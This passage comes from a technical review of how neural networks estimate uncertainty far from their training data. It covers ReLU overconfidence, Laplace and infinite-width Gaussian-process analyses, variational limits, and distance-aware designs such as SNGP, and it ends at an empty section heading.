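Engineers often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout gets similar variety from a single network by switching off random units for each prediction.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) proves that four common uncertainty scores computed from collections of ReLU classifiers each approach a fixed value as one input feature grows without limit. The scores are the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The proof requires every class score to have a nonzero slope along every input feature in the linear region where each network eventually stays as the feature grows.

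A GP classifier's uncertainty also approaches a fixed value far from the data, so this is not a fault in itself. The problem is that the networks' value has no connection with the prior. Suppose five networks separate two classes, and each becomes certain far from the data. If all five favour the same class, all four scores indicate complete certainty. If they split three to two, the averaged prediction is 60–40, and the entropy is 0.67 against a maximum of 0.69. The outcome depends on how the five networks' linear formulas extend into regions without data, and it stays the same further along the same ray.

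In plots for a simple two-class problem, Ulmer and Cinà found large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty, as the theorem predicts. An "anchored" ensemble, whose training keeps its members more diverse, had fewer such areas. For one classifier, about 6% of the plotted points had a zero slope somewhere, so the proof did not cover them. Ulmer and Cinà also leave open whether the result extends to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many language models use.

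### What a distribution over the weights changes

A Bayesian network averages its predictions over many settings of the weights, which limits its confidence. The version that takes the least compute, the Laplace approximation, starts from a trained network and replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained values. The Gaussian's covariance comes from the curvature of the log posterior at those values. In directions where the posterior falls off steeply, the data constrain the weights tightly and the variance is small. The last-layer Laplace approximation does this only for the final layer and keeps the earlier layers fixed.

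For two classes, let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the score gap. Averaging over the Gaussian gives approximately

$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

In the last region, the final layer's inputs grow in proportion to distance. The mean gap is a weighted sum of those inputs, so it grows linearly and its variance grows quadratically. The square root in the denominator of $z$ therefore also grows linearly, and $z$ approaches a constant.

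Take a mean gap of $0.5d$ and a variance of $0.25d^2$ at distance $d$.

| Distance | Confidence with fixed weights | Confidence with Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 82.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 83.1% |

Far from the data, almost every setting of the weights gives a gap so large that the network assigns one class a probability close to 1. The averaged confidence therefore approaches the posterior probability that the gap grows in the favoured direction. In the example, the slope is one standard deviation above zero, so this probability is 84%, which the formula approximates as 83%.

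Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a general bound, using the same formula for $z$. With a Gaussian on the last layer's weights, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the limiting confidence is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}},\qquad b=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the combination of weights that the Gaussian pins down most tightly. A similar bound holds for a Gaussian over all layers. The Gaussian doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule, but the proofs cover only two classes.

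The bound is below 1 but may be too close to 1 to be useful. If $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is 10 and the smallest variance is 0.01, $b$ is about 160, and the bound differs from 1 only in the seventieth decimal place. The actual limit can be much lower, because it depends on the variance along the particular ray. But the limit is still about 99% along a ray whose slope is three posterior standard deviations from zero.

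The limit also differs from the prior. If the weights have a prior mean of zero, the prior prediction is 50%, compared with a limit of 83% in the example. If the prior variance of the slope is 1, the posterior variance is 0.25 times the prior variance at every distance. In its last region, the network fails to return to the prior in the same way as the Bayesian straight line.

Users can lower the limit by assuming a larger prior variance for the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence falls as this variance rises, and that it approaches the ordinary network's confidence as the variance goes to zero. Confidence also falls near the data, so a variance large enough to make predictions far from the data uncertain can make predictions near it underconfident. The method doesn't move the boundary between the two classes, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

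*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, traces the remaining overconfidence to the growth rates. It adds infinitely many ReLU features so that the variance grows with the cube of distance, which makes $z$ shrink towards zero and the confidence fall towards 50%.

### Infinitely wide networks

The Laplace results concern an approximate posterior for a finite network. Infinitely wide networks allow exact Bayesian calculations because they are Gaussian processes. Neal showed this for one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to any number of layers and gave a formula for computing each layer's kernel from the previous one. Whether an infinitely wide Bayesian network returns to its prior therefore depends on its kernel.

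For one hidden layer of ReLU units without bias terms (the constants that a network adds to each unit's input), the prior variance grows with the square of an input's distance from the origin. The correlation between the function's values at two inputs depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them, seen from the origin:

$$\rho(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The angle between two inputs on the same ray is zero, so the function's values there are perfectly correlated, however far apart the inputs are.

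Suppose the network's prior variance is 1 at distance 1 from the origin, and we observe a single value of 2 at a point that far out, with noise variance 0.1. The exact posterior at distance $d$ from the origin is as follows.

| Angle from the reading | Correlation with the reading's location | Posterior mean | Posterior variance ÷ prior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | $1.82d$ | 0.09 |
| 60° | 0.61 | $1.11d$ | 0.66 |
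| 90° | 0.32 | $0.58d$ | 0.91 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The network is at its prior only in the direction exactly opposite the reading. In every other direction, the mean moves away from the prior in proportion to distance, and the variance ratio stays constant. Adding bias terms changes the numbers slightly, but the correlation still approaches a fixed value along each ray.

More layers make the problem worse. Applying the formula repeatedly raises the correlation at 90° from 0.32 with one hidden layer to 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. The correlation at 180° rises from zero to 0.32 and then 0.49. With two or more layers, a single reading therefore affects predictions in all directions, at any distance. Lee and colleagues plot how the correlation varies less with angle as layers are added, for up to nine layers.

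They also found that the GP's uncertainty was strongly correlated with prediction errors on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. Those test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the finding does not rule out poor behaviour on other inputs. D'Angelo and Henning ran exact inference with the ReLU kernel on two clusters of points and reported that the uncertainty did not follow the data.

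#### Units that saturate, and units that oscillate

Before the ReLU became standard, most networks used S-shaped units such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose output levels off for large inputs. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) notes that the infinite-width kernel for one such curve, the error function, has a closed form. The extreme case, in which each unit outputs either −1 or +1, can be derived directly. Without biases, a random unit gives opposite outputs for two inputs at angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the correlation between the outputs is $1-2\theta/\pi$.

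The prior variance is now the same everywhere, and predictions no longer grow. But the correlation along a ray is still 1. With the same reading of 2, the posterior mean is 1.82 and the variance is 0.09 at every distance along the reading's ray. At 60° from that ray, the mean is 0.61 and the variance is 0.90. Ordinary S-shaped units approach this behaviour far from the origin, where nearly all have levelled off. Saturation therefore stops predictions from growing as they do in ReLU networks, but it doesn't make them return to the prior.

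A network whose units compute a cosine comes much closer to returning to the prior. D'Angelo and Henning give its infinite-width kernel, which is a constant plus two squared exponentials. One depends on the distance between the two inputs, and the other on the distance between one input and the mirror image of the other through the origin. Both shrink toward zero as those distances grow, leaving only the constant, which comes from the output's bias and acts like the prior on the overall level discussed earlier. An infinitely wide network can therefore return to the prior up to that constant, and whether it does depends on the activation function.

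### Wide networks trained by gradient descent

Most networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and Bayes' rule plays no part. A different kernel describes what this does to very wide networks. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the neural tangent kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x'),$$

the dot product of the output's derivatives with respect to all the weights $w$. It measures how much a training step that changes the output at one input also changes it at the other.

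Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, set out the main results, which they trace to Jacot and colleagues and to Lee and colleagues. At infinite width and a small enough learning rate, the kernel stays constant throughout training. With squared error as the loss, a network that starts as the random function $f_0$ ends as

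$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(\mathbf y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $\mathbf y$ the readings. Averaged over random starts, this is the posterior mean of a noise-free GP with kernel $\Theta$. The spread of an ensemble around that mean is not a Bayesian posterior variance for any prior they identify. Training only the last layer, by contrast, gives an exact sample from the posterior of the infinite-width GP.

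For ReLU networks, the tangent kernel also grows along a ray and depends on the angle. For a network without biases, trained on one noise-free reading of 2 at one unit from the origin, the starting function and the tangent kernel with the reading are both $d$ times their values at the reading when evaluated at distance $d$ on the same ray. The random starting values therefore cancel, and every member of the ensemble predicts $f_\infty=2d$ at any distance along that ray. With one hidden layer, the members disagree at 60° to the reading, but their variance there is 65% of what it was before training, at every distance.

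*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, for infinitely wide fully connected networks whose activation functions meet two assumptions, some finite training sets make the average trained output unbounded. Adding one layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, keeps this average bounded. A bounded prediction can still be far from the prior, as with the saturating units.

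The tangent kernel and the last-region argument both imply that ReLU networks extrapolate linearly. *Exactness at Inference* points out that the kernel describes the function that gradient descent finds, while the regions describe what the architecture can represent. The last-region argument therefore holds for a ReLU network of any finite width, however it was trained.

Juengermann and colleagues describe a method by He and colleagues that makes the ensemble properly Bayesian. It modifies training so that the ensemble matches a GP posterior with $\Theta$ as its prior covariance. For a ReLU network, this corrects the inference, but the kernel's correlations still do not decay along a ray.

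### Simple approximations between two clusters

Exact inference is infeasible for most finite networks, so practitioners often use variational inference, which approximates the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. The most common choice, the mean-field Gaussian, treats the weights as independent. Monte Carlo dropout can also be interpreted as a variational method.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked whether these families can represent higher uncertainty in a gap between two clusters of data. For a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and a mean-field Gaussian over its weights, they prove that

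$$\mathrm{Var}f(r)\le\mathrm{Var}f(p)+\mathrm{Var}f(q)$$

for certain points $r$ between $p$ and $q$. The line through the points must either pass through the origin, or cross at right angles a plane on which one input is zero. The point $r$ must also be closer to the origin or the plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

For Monte Carlo dropout in the same architecture, the variance is a convex function of the input, provided that the inputs themselves aren't dropped. The variance anywhere on the line between any two points is therefore at most the larger of the variances at those points. For example, if the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters, dropout allows a variance of at most 0.01 between them. The mean-field Gaussian allows at most 0.02, on the lines that the theorem covers. A GP with a prior variance of 1 and a decaying kernel would have a variance near 1 in a wide enough gap.

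In the dropout proof, the first layer is fixed, so the output variance is a sum of squared unit outputs, each multiplied by the variance of one output weight. The square of a ReLU unit's output is convex and the multipliers are never negative, so the output variance is convex too. This relies on the approximation's assumption that the weights are independent, because correlated weights could add negative terms that break the convexity. The limit comes from the family of distributions, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove it.

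Foong and colleagues also prove that with two hidden layers instead of one, both families can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance on a bounded region, if the network is wide enough. Good approximations therefore exist for deeper networks, but training may not find them, and similar failures often persisted in their experiments. If dropout also removes inputs, the guarantee fails at any depth because the variance cannot be small at two points where the mean predictions differ substantially.

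At infinite width, mean-field inference can fail in the opposite way. Juengermann and colleagues cite a proof by Coker and colleagues that, for networks with error-function units, the predictive mean goes to zero at every input regardless of the data. The model is at its prior mean far from the data only because it is at its prior mean everywhere.

### Telling the prior's faults from the approximation's

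Exact inference for a Bayesian straight line also gives a convex variance, so convexity alone does not show that an approximation is bad. Foong and colleagues therefore kept the one-layer network and its prior but changed the method of inference. They compared the approximations with the infinite-width GP and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as close to exact. These two references gave almost indistinguishable results, with markedly higher variance between the clusters than at them. The approximations' failure to show this increase therefore comes from the approximate inference rather than from the network or its prior.

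An example with exact inference shows that the overconfidence along rays comes from the prior. The example is an infinitely wide one-layer ReLU network with a single input $x$, standard Gaussian weights and biases in its hidden layer, no output bias, and noise-free readings at −3 and 3. At $x=0$, the posterior variance is 53% of the prior variance, whereas Foong and colleagues' theorem implies that a mean-field Gaussian that fits both readings exactly would have no variance there. To the right of 3, the ratio of posterior to prior variance rises from zero but never exceeds 9.3%, however large $x$ becomes. Exact inference therefore recovers the uncertainty between the readings, but a million units to the right the model is still nearly as certain, relative to its prior, as it was just outside the data.

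An ordinary trained network uses a single setting of the weights, so it has no epistemic uncertainty. The Laplace approximation adds some, but a Gaussian over the slopes of a fixed linear formula still gives a constant ratio of mean to standard deviation, as would an exact posterior over those slopes.

The choice of prior over weights can also make returning to the prior less useful. Foong and colleagues note that it is common to give every weight an independent standard Gaussian prior, whatever the size of the network. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this gives the output at the origin a prior standard deviation of about 1,000. If the outputs in the data are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a network that returned perfectly to that prior would give error bars about a thousand times too wide.

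## Network designs that build in sensitivity to distance

Of the units considered so far, only the cosine lets an infinitely wide network return to its prior, up to a constant. Several groups have tried to get the same behaviour in networks that are practical to train.

### Units that give a stationary kernel

Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, work out how the weights of such a network determine its kernel. Suppose each unit in a single hidden layer computes $\sqrt2\sin(wx+b)$, with the bias $b$ spread evenly over a full period. At infinite width the kernel is

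$$k(x,x')=\int p(w)\cos\big(w(x-x')\big)\,dw,$$

where $p(w)$ is the prior on the input weights. Choosing that prior therefore amounts to choosing the kernel. Gaussian weights with standard deviation $s$ give a squared exponential kernel with length scale $1/s$. Student-t weights give a Matérn kernel, which belongs to a standard family that allows rougher functions.

A stationary kernel must also decay with distance to return to the prior, although Meronen and colleagues write that stationarity results in this return. Periodic kernels, for example, are stationary but do not decay. Drawing the weights from a continuous density ensures that the kernel decays, because cosines of many different frequencies cancel out at large distances.

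The link also covers two piecewise linear units, a triangle wave and a periodic version of the ReLU. A triangle wave is a sine plus weaker sines at odd multiples of its frequency, so its kernel is the intended one plus weaker copies with shorter length scales. The intended kernel accounts for 98.6% of the variance, and the copies also decay with distance.

At finite width, the outcome depends on whether the frequencies stay uncertain. If training fixes them, the network is the sum of cosines discussed earlier, which enough data can make certain everywhere. If the posterior also covers the frequencies, a slight doubt about each one becomes complete doubt about its wave's phase far away. Without an output bias, the posterior mean then returns to zero, and the variance settles at

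$$\sum_k \mathbb E\big[v_k^2\mid\mathcal D\big],$$

where $v_k$ are the output weights. Before the data, the same sum is the prior variance. But large readings imply large output weights, so the data can change it. A finite network with exact inference thus returns to its prior mean but to a revised variance, and the revision shrinks as the network gets wider.

Exact inference of this kind is realistic only for small networks. Meronen and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with 30 hidden units. For deep networks, they report that periodic units performed about as well as ordinary ones on familiar data and helped detect unfamiliar inputs.

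#### Units that respond only locally

A year earlier, *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (Meronen, Irwanto and Solin, 2020) had derived non-oscillating units that imitate the Matérn kernels. Each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and a multiple of $x^{\nu-1/2}e^{-\lambda x}$ for positive ones, so its response decays to zero for large inputs. The parameter $\nu$ sets the smoothness, and as $\nu$ goes to infinity the unit becomes the bell curve of a radial basis function network.

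With Gaussian biases, most of these units respond near the origin, which puts a bell-shaped envelope around the kernel:

$$k(x,x')\propto e^{-x^2/2\sigma_m^2}\;k_{\text{Matérn}}(x-x')\;e^{-x'^2/2\sigma_m^2},\qquad \sigma_m^2=2\sigma_b^2+\ell^2.$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the biases. If $\sigma_b$ and $\ell$ are both 1, the prior variance at $x=5$ is 0.02% of its value at the origin.

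Dividing the function by the envelope leaves an ordinary stationary GP, so at infinite width the exact posterior meets both conditions for returning to the prior. However, as in the radial basis function network described earlier, the prior variance vanishes far from the origin, leaving nearly all the probability close to a function value of zero. The 2021 paper gives this as the reason for using periodic units. The problem is less serious for classification, because equal scores still give equal probabilities.

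The experiments in the 2020 paper were mostly on classification. In one, the researchers took a pre-trained image network, added one layer, trained it on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. When the added layer used ReLU units, the variance did not separate the known classes from the unknown ones. Matérn units partly separated them, and rougher units did so better. Both versions were 97% accurate on the known classes, but the Matérn version had a lower negative log-likelihood (0.11 against 0.18).

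A similar test used simulated signals from 100 kinds of radar emitter. Matérn units separated unknown emitters better than ReLU units did, at nearly the same accuracy (59.3% and 59.5%). The researchers approximated the posterior with Monte Carlo dropout and changed one layer of a deep network, whereas their theory covers a single infinitely wide layer. They acknowledge that the benefits in finite networks are only empirical. Matérn units are also harder to train because they output almost zero for most inputs, although a suitable learning rate was usually enough to overcome this.

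### Adding infinitely many ReLU features

A Bayesian ReLU network stays overconfident far away because the mean and the standard deviation of its scores grow at the same rate. Kristiadi and colleagues kept the ReLU and made the variance grow faster. Their method places features $\max(0,x-c)$ at evenly spaced points $c$ along the line and gives each one a random weight. With finitely many features, the input eventually passes the last one, and from there the variance grows with the square of distance. With infinitely many, the input keeps passing new ones, and the variance at $x$ is

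$$\sigma^2\int_0^x(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{\sigma^2x^3}{3}.$$

A mirror image covers negative inputs, and with several input dimensions the method averages the kernels of the coordinates. The result is a zero-mean GP with almost no variance near the origin, where the user centres the training data. Adding it to a trained Bayesian network leaves the mean prediction unchanged everywhere and the variance nearly unchanged close to the data.

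Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the extended network's probability for each of $C$ classes tends to $1/C$ along every ray from the origin. The proof relies on two approximations: it treats the network as linear in its weights, and it replaces the average of the softmax with a closed formula. The running example has a mean score gap of $0.5d$ at distance $d$. Changing its variance from $0.25d^2$ to $0.25d^3$ has this effect:

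| Distance | Confidence, variance $0.25d^2$ | Confidence, variance $0.25d^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 62.3% |
| 20 | 82.9% | 58.8% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 54.0% |

Confidence approaches 50% slowly because the score that determines it shrinks only as one over the square root of distance. Confidence falls to 51% at a distance of about 1,600.

Far from the data, the class probabilities go to $1/C$ whatever the base rates are. The model is then maximally uncertain about the class, which differs from returning to a fixed prior variance. The variance grows without limit and the mean gap is still $0.5d$, so a regression model built this way would follow its last straight line forever, with ever wider error bars. The added features also dominate the prior variance, and data near the origin barely affect them far away. The ratio of posterior to prior variance therefore tends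 to 1, but the mean never returns to the prior mean, as with Brownian motion.

To test the limit, the researchers multiplied the pixel values of test images by larger and larger numbers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary Bayesian network's confidence stayed far above 10%, the level of a uniform guess among ten classes, while the extended network's confidence fell to 10% at small multiples.

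Unfamiliar images in practice differ from familiar ones in more than brightness. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also placed features on the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the data than it does in pixels. They measured the false positive rate of out-of-distribution detection at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets. It fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for the digits but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Tuning the variance on noise images as well lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. An ensemble's rate was 23.0% on the digits and 51.0% on CIFAR-10.

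### Combining a classifier with density models

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, reach low confidence without a distribution over the weights. Their approach combines the classifier with estimates of how probable the input itself is. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be an ordinary network's probability for class $y$ out of $K$. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be a density fitted to the training inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ a broader one for everything else. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally likely beforehand, the combined prediction is

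$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,q(y\mid x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Because the network's output $q$ cannot exceed 1, every class gets a probability close to $1/K$ once $p_{\text{in}}$ is small enough relative to $p_{\text{out}}$, however confident the network is.

Suppose there is one input and ten classes, both densities are bell curves around zero, with standard deviations 1 and 2, and the network always gives some class 100%. The combined confidence is 15.8% at distance 3 and 10.02% at distance 5. The calculation doesn't depend on the network, so it also covers whole neighbourhoods. For example, no input between distances 4.5 and 5.5 can get a confidence above 10.1%. Meinke and Hein describe their certificates for regions around unfamiliar inputs as the first of this kind. They report that leading detection methods failed on the worst-case inputs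 in such regions, while their model kept its guarantee and detected ordinary unfamiliar images about as well as those methods.

The guarantee requires $p_{\text{out}}$ to fall off more slowly than $p_{\text{in}}$. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the combined confidence would climb back towards 100% with distance from the data.

If the classes' base rates replaced the uniform $1/K$, the same formula would return to those rates far from the data. This is therefore one of the few designs in which the user can specify that distant prediction directly.

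### A Gaussian process on learned features

Pixels are a poor measure of how much two photographs differ, so a GP on raw images performs badly. Deep kernel learning, which several groups developed from 2008 onwards, first passes the input through a network $h$ and then applies an ordinary kernel to the resulting features:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2\right).$$

The GP returns to its prior when the features are far from those of the training data, but an unfamiliar input can have familiar features. A network that separates cats from dogs may keep only what distinguishes the two, and it can then map a bicycle to the same place as the cats, where the GP's variance is as low for the bicycle as for a cat. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call this feature collapse, a term they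 connect with earlier observations by van Amersfoort and colleagues and by Behrmann and colleagues. Training the network and the GP together does not prevent it, because the training loss does not penalize mapping unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones.

Joint training can also be unstable. Meronen and colleagues found that a deep kernel method was 50.7% accurate on a diabetes dataset with 768 cases, compared with 76.6% for their network with Matérn units.

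#### SNGP

The best-known remedy is Google's spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). SNGP replaces a network's last layer with an approximate GP and limits how much each earlier layer can distort distances.

The paper calls a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the average squared distance to the training inputs. This average equals the squared distance to the centre of the data plus a constant, so it does not reflect gaps between clusters. With equal clusters at −10 and 10, the average is 100 at the midpoint and 200 at each cluster. A GP with a short length scale, however, is uncertain at the midpoint and confident at the clusters. The GP, which the paper offers as a model example, therefore fails the definition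 as written. The 2022 version requires only that uncertainty rise with a suitable distance from the training examples.

The limit on distortion works for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its own input, $h_l(x)=x+g_l(x)$. Suppose that each $g_l$ changes by at most $a$ times the change in its input. By the triangle inequality, a block's outputs for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are at least

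$$\lVert x-x'\rVert-\lVert g_l(x)-g_l(x')\rVert\ge(1-a)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

apart, and at most $(1+a)\lVert x-x'\rVert$ apart. Applying this to $L$ blocks in turn gives

$$(1-a)^L\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le(1+a)^L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The lower bound rules out feature collapse, but it weakens quickly with depth. For $a=0.5$ and 10 blocks, the lower and upper factors are 0.001 and 58. Moving an input by 1,000 units is then guaranteed to move its features by only about one unit, a distance at which the kernel's correlation is still 0.61. With $a=0.95$, the lower factor is about $10^{-13}$. A small $a$ gives a useful lower bound, with a factor of 0.35 for $a=0.1$, but each block can then change its input only slightly. These bounds describe the worst case, and a trained network may preserve distances much better.

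Spectral normalization enforces the limit during training. At each step it estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit $c$. The algorithm works with any positive $c$, but the lower bound needs a limit below 1. At exactly 1 the factor $(1-a)^L$ is zero, although Liu and colleagues include that value in their proposition. Above 1 a block can cancel its own input and map different inputs to the same point.

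Reducing the number of dimensions also makes the lower bound fail. A linear layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only along the 90 directions it ignores. Adding a nonlinear function does not help, because every continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one gives some different inputs the same output. Liu and colleagues answer that a network can still roughly preserve distances among realistic inputs, which occupy only a small part of the space of all possible images or sentences. This is plausible for inputs like the training data, but unfamiliar inputs may lie outside that part of the space.

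#### The output layer and the results

SNGP's output layer approximates its GP with a finite set of random cosines, so in principle it has the weakness of such sums described earlier. Under the same approximation, a training example to which the model gives probability $p$ reduces the variance near it in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is small when the model is confident. Ten examples with identical features and $p=0.99$ lower the variance there only from 1 to 0.91. The variance can therefore differ little between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, even when the earlier layers preserve distances.

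Liu and colleagues use two crescent-shaped classes of points to illustrate why SNGP needs both changes. With spectral normalization alone, the ordinary last layer stayed confident far from the data. With the GP layer alone, features collapsed and confidence remained high near a third, unseen group of points. Only the combination lowered confidence away from the training data. They report that SNGP outperformed other single-network methods and was competitive with ensembles, both on image datasets and on a test of whether a chatbot recognises requests outside its remit.

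Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced DUE in 2021. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) groups it with SNGP as a method that pairs a distance-preserving network with a GP output layer. Both methods require changing the architecture and training of the whole network, and both measure distance in the learned feature space.

#### A guarantee in the features alone

In *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024) do not constrain the earlier layers. They take a trained classifier and fit one GP per class to predict the class score from the 32 values of an intermediate layer. Each GP returns to its prior far from its class's training features. The detector compares its predictions for a new image with those for held-out familiar images and flags the new image if they differ too much.

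They prove that the detector flags every input whose features are far enough from those of the predicted class. With the length scales held fixed, the condition is

$$d^2>-\tfrac12\ln\frac{2a\lambda}{m},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest training features in units set by the length scales, $m$ is the number of training points, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix, and $a$ depends on the alarm threshold. If $a=1$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $m=1{,}000$, any input more than 2.3 units away sets off the alarm.

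The experiments suggest that the detector's performance depends heavily on the features. When Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on handwritten digits and set the threshold to accept 95% of them, the detector flagged every test image from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It also flagged 76% of pictures of clothing, which look more like the digits, while the best competing method flagged 61%. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, a dataset of varied photographs, the detector flagged only 18% of the house numbers. The theorem held in both cases, but most of the house numbers evidently did not land far enough from the ImageNet training features to be flagged.

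### Neural processes with a distance penalty

More recent work applies the same idea to other kinds of network. A neural process takes a new input and a small set of labelled examples, called the context, and outputs a distribution for the new input's label. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (Venkataramanan and Denzler, 2025) adds a part that maps all inputs to features and weights each context example by its closeness to the new input.

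To stop the features from collapsing, they add a penalty to the training loss. For each layer, it compares the smallest and largest singular values $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ of the weight matrix, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors least and most, with two chosen limits:

$$\max(0,\lambda_1-\sigma_{\min})^2+\max(0,\sigma_{\max}-\lambda_2)^2.$$

Unlike spectral normalization, this penalty discourages layers from shrinking distances as well as from stretching them, so the method doesn't rely on residual blocks. But the penalty enforces the constraint only approximately, and Venkataramanan and Denzler acknowledge that the model can occasionally be overconfident as a result. The penalty also doesn't cover the directions a layer discards when it reduces dimension. For example, a layer that maps 100 numbers to 10 can have ten singular values of exactly 1, and so incur no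 penalty, while discarding 90 directions.

The paper states that far from the context, the weights on the examples tend to zero and the model falls back on a standard normal distribution for its internal variables. This does not follow from the paper's formula, which makes the weights sum to 1 at any distance. With one feature and context examples at distances 100 and 101, the weights are 73% and 27%, the same as at distances 0 and 1. Far from the context, the weights therefore approach values that depend on the direction of the new input, and the context still affects the prediction.

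The measured results are stronger than the theory. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar (100 is perfect) was 97.1, compared with 93.7 for the best other neural process and 76.3 for an ordinary network. For unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, a related collection, adding the penalty to the same design raised the area from 87.9 to 90.6, while spectral normalization reached 89.7. The penalty also cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.042 to 0.011, with almost no loss of accuracy.

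### Spline networks

Ataei and colleagues work with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection applies its own adjustable curve to a single number. The curves are splines, which are made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. Their earlier method, DAREK, takes the knots from the training inputs and computes a worst-case error bound that grows between knots. The interpolation part of the bound is zero at each knot.

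With more than one input, the interpolation part can be zero at points that are not knots, because the method bounds the error separately for each coordinate and adds the results. For example, if the knots are $(-1,0)$ and $(1,2)$, the first coordinate has knots at −1 and 1 and the second at 0 and 2, so the sum is also zero at $(-1,2)$ and $(1,0)$, where there may be no data. In general, $m$ knots in $n$ dimensions produce $m^n$ zeros, only $m$ of which are at knots. With 15 knots and 100 inputs, there are more than $10^{117}$ zeros.

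The repair, which they call drainage, leaves the bound $u(x)$ as it is in a small box around the nearest real knot. Everywhere else it uses

$$\max\left\{u(x),\;\eta\,\frac{d(x)}{\Delta}\right\},$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance to the nearest real knot, $\Delta$ is the spacing from that knot to its nearest neighbour on the grid, and $\eta$ is a gain. They prove that uncertainty then never falls as an input moves straight away from its nearest real knot. The box's half-width $\epsilon$ must be less than half the smallest gap between neighbouring knots on any axis, and the gain must be at least $\Delta U_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $U_{\max}$ is the largest value of the original bound in the region closest to that knot.

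To test this, they define sampled distance-awareness as the share of random test points at which a small step away from the nearest knot does not lower the uncertainty. Uncertainty unrelated to distance would score about 50%. They measured this share on a synthetic function with two inputs and on a task with 100 inputs, locating faces in photographs.

| Model | Two inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
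| One-layer spline network, original bound | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| The same with drainage | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 99.6% |
| Ensemble of one-layer spline networks | 44.9% | 52.1% |

Ataei and colleagues say that they set the gain in the two-input test to satisfy the theorem's conditions, which would imply a score of 100%. The score was slightly lower, which suggests that the conditions did not hold everywhere. In a further test, larger gains did reach 100%.

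A design can get a perfect score and still produce useless error bars. The score depends only on the direction of change, so an uncertainty equal to one billionth of the distance would score 100%. Distance is also measured to the nearest knot rather than to the nearest training point, and the two-input test had 1,000 training points but only five knots. Drainage grows in proportion to distance without limit, so the design is distance-aware but does not return to a fixed prior variance.

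### Distance in the input or in the features

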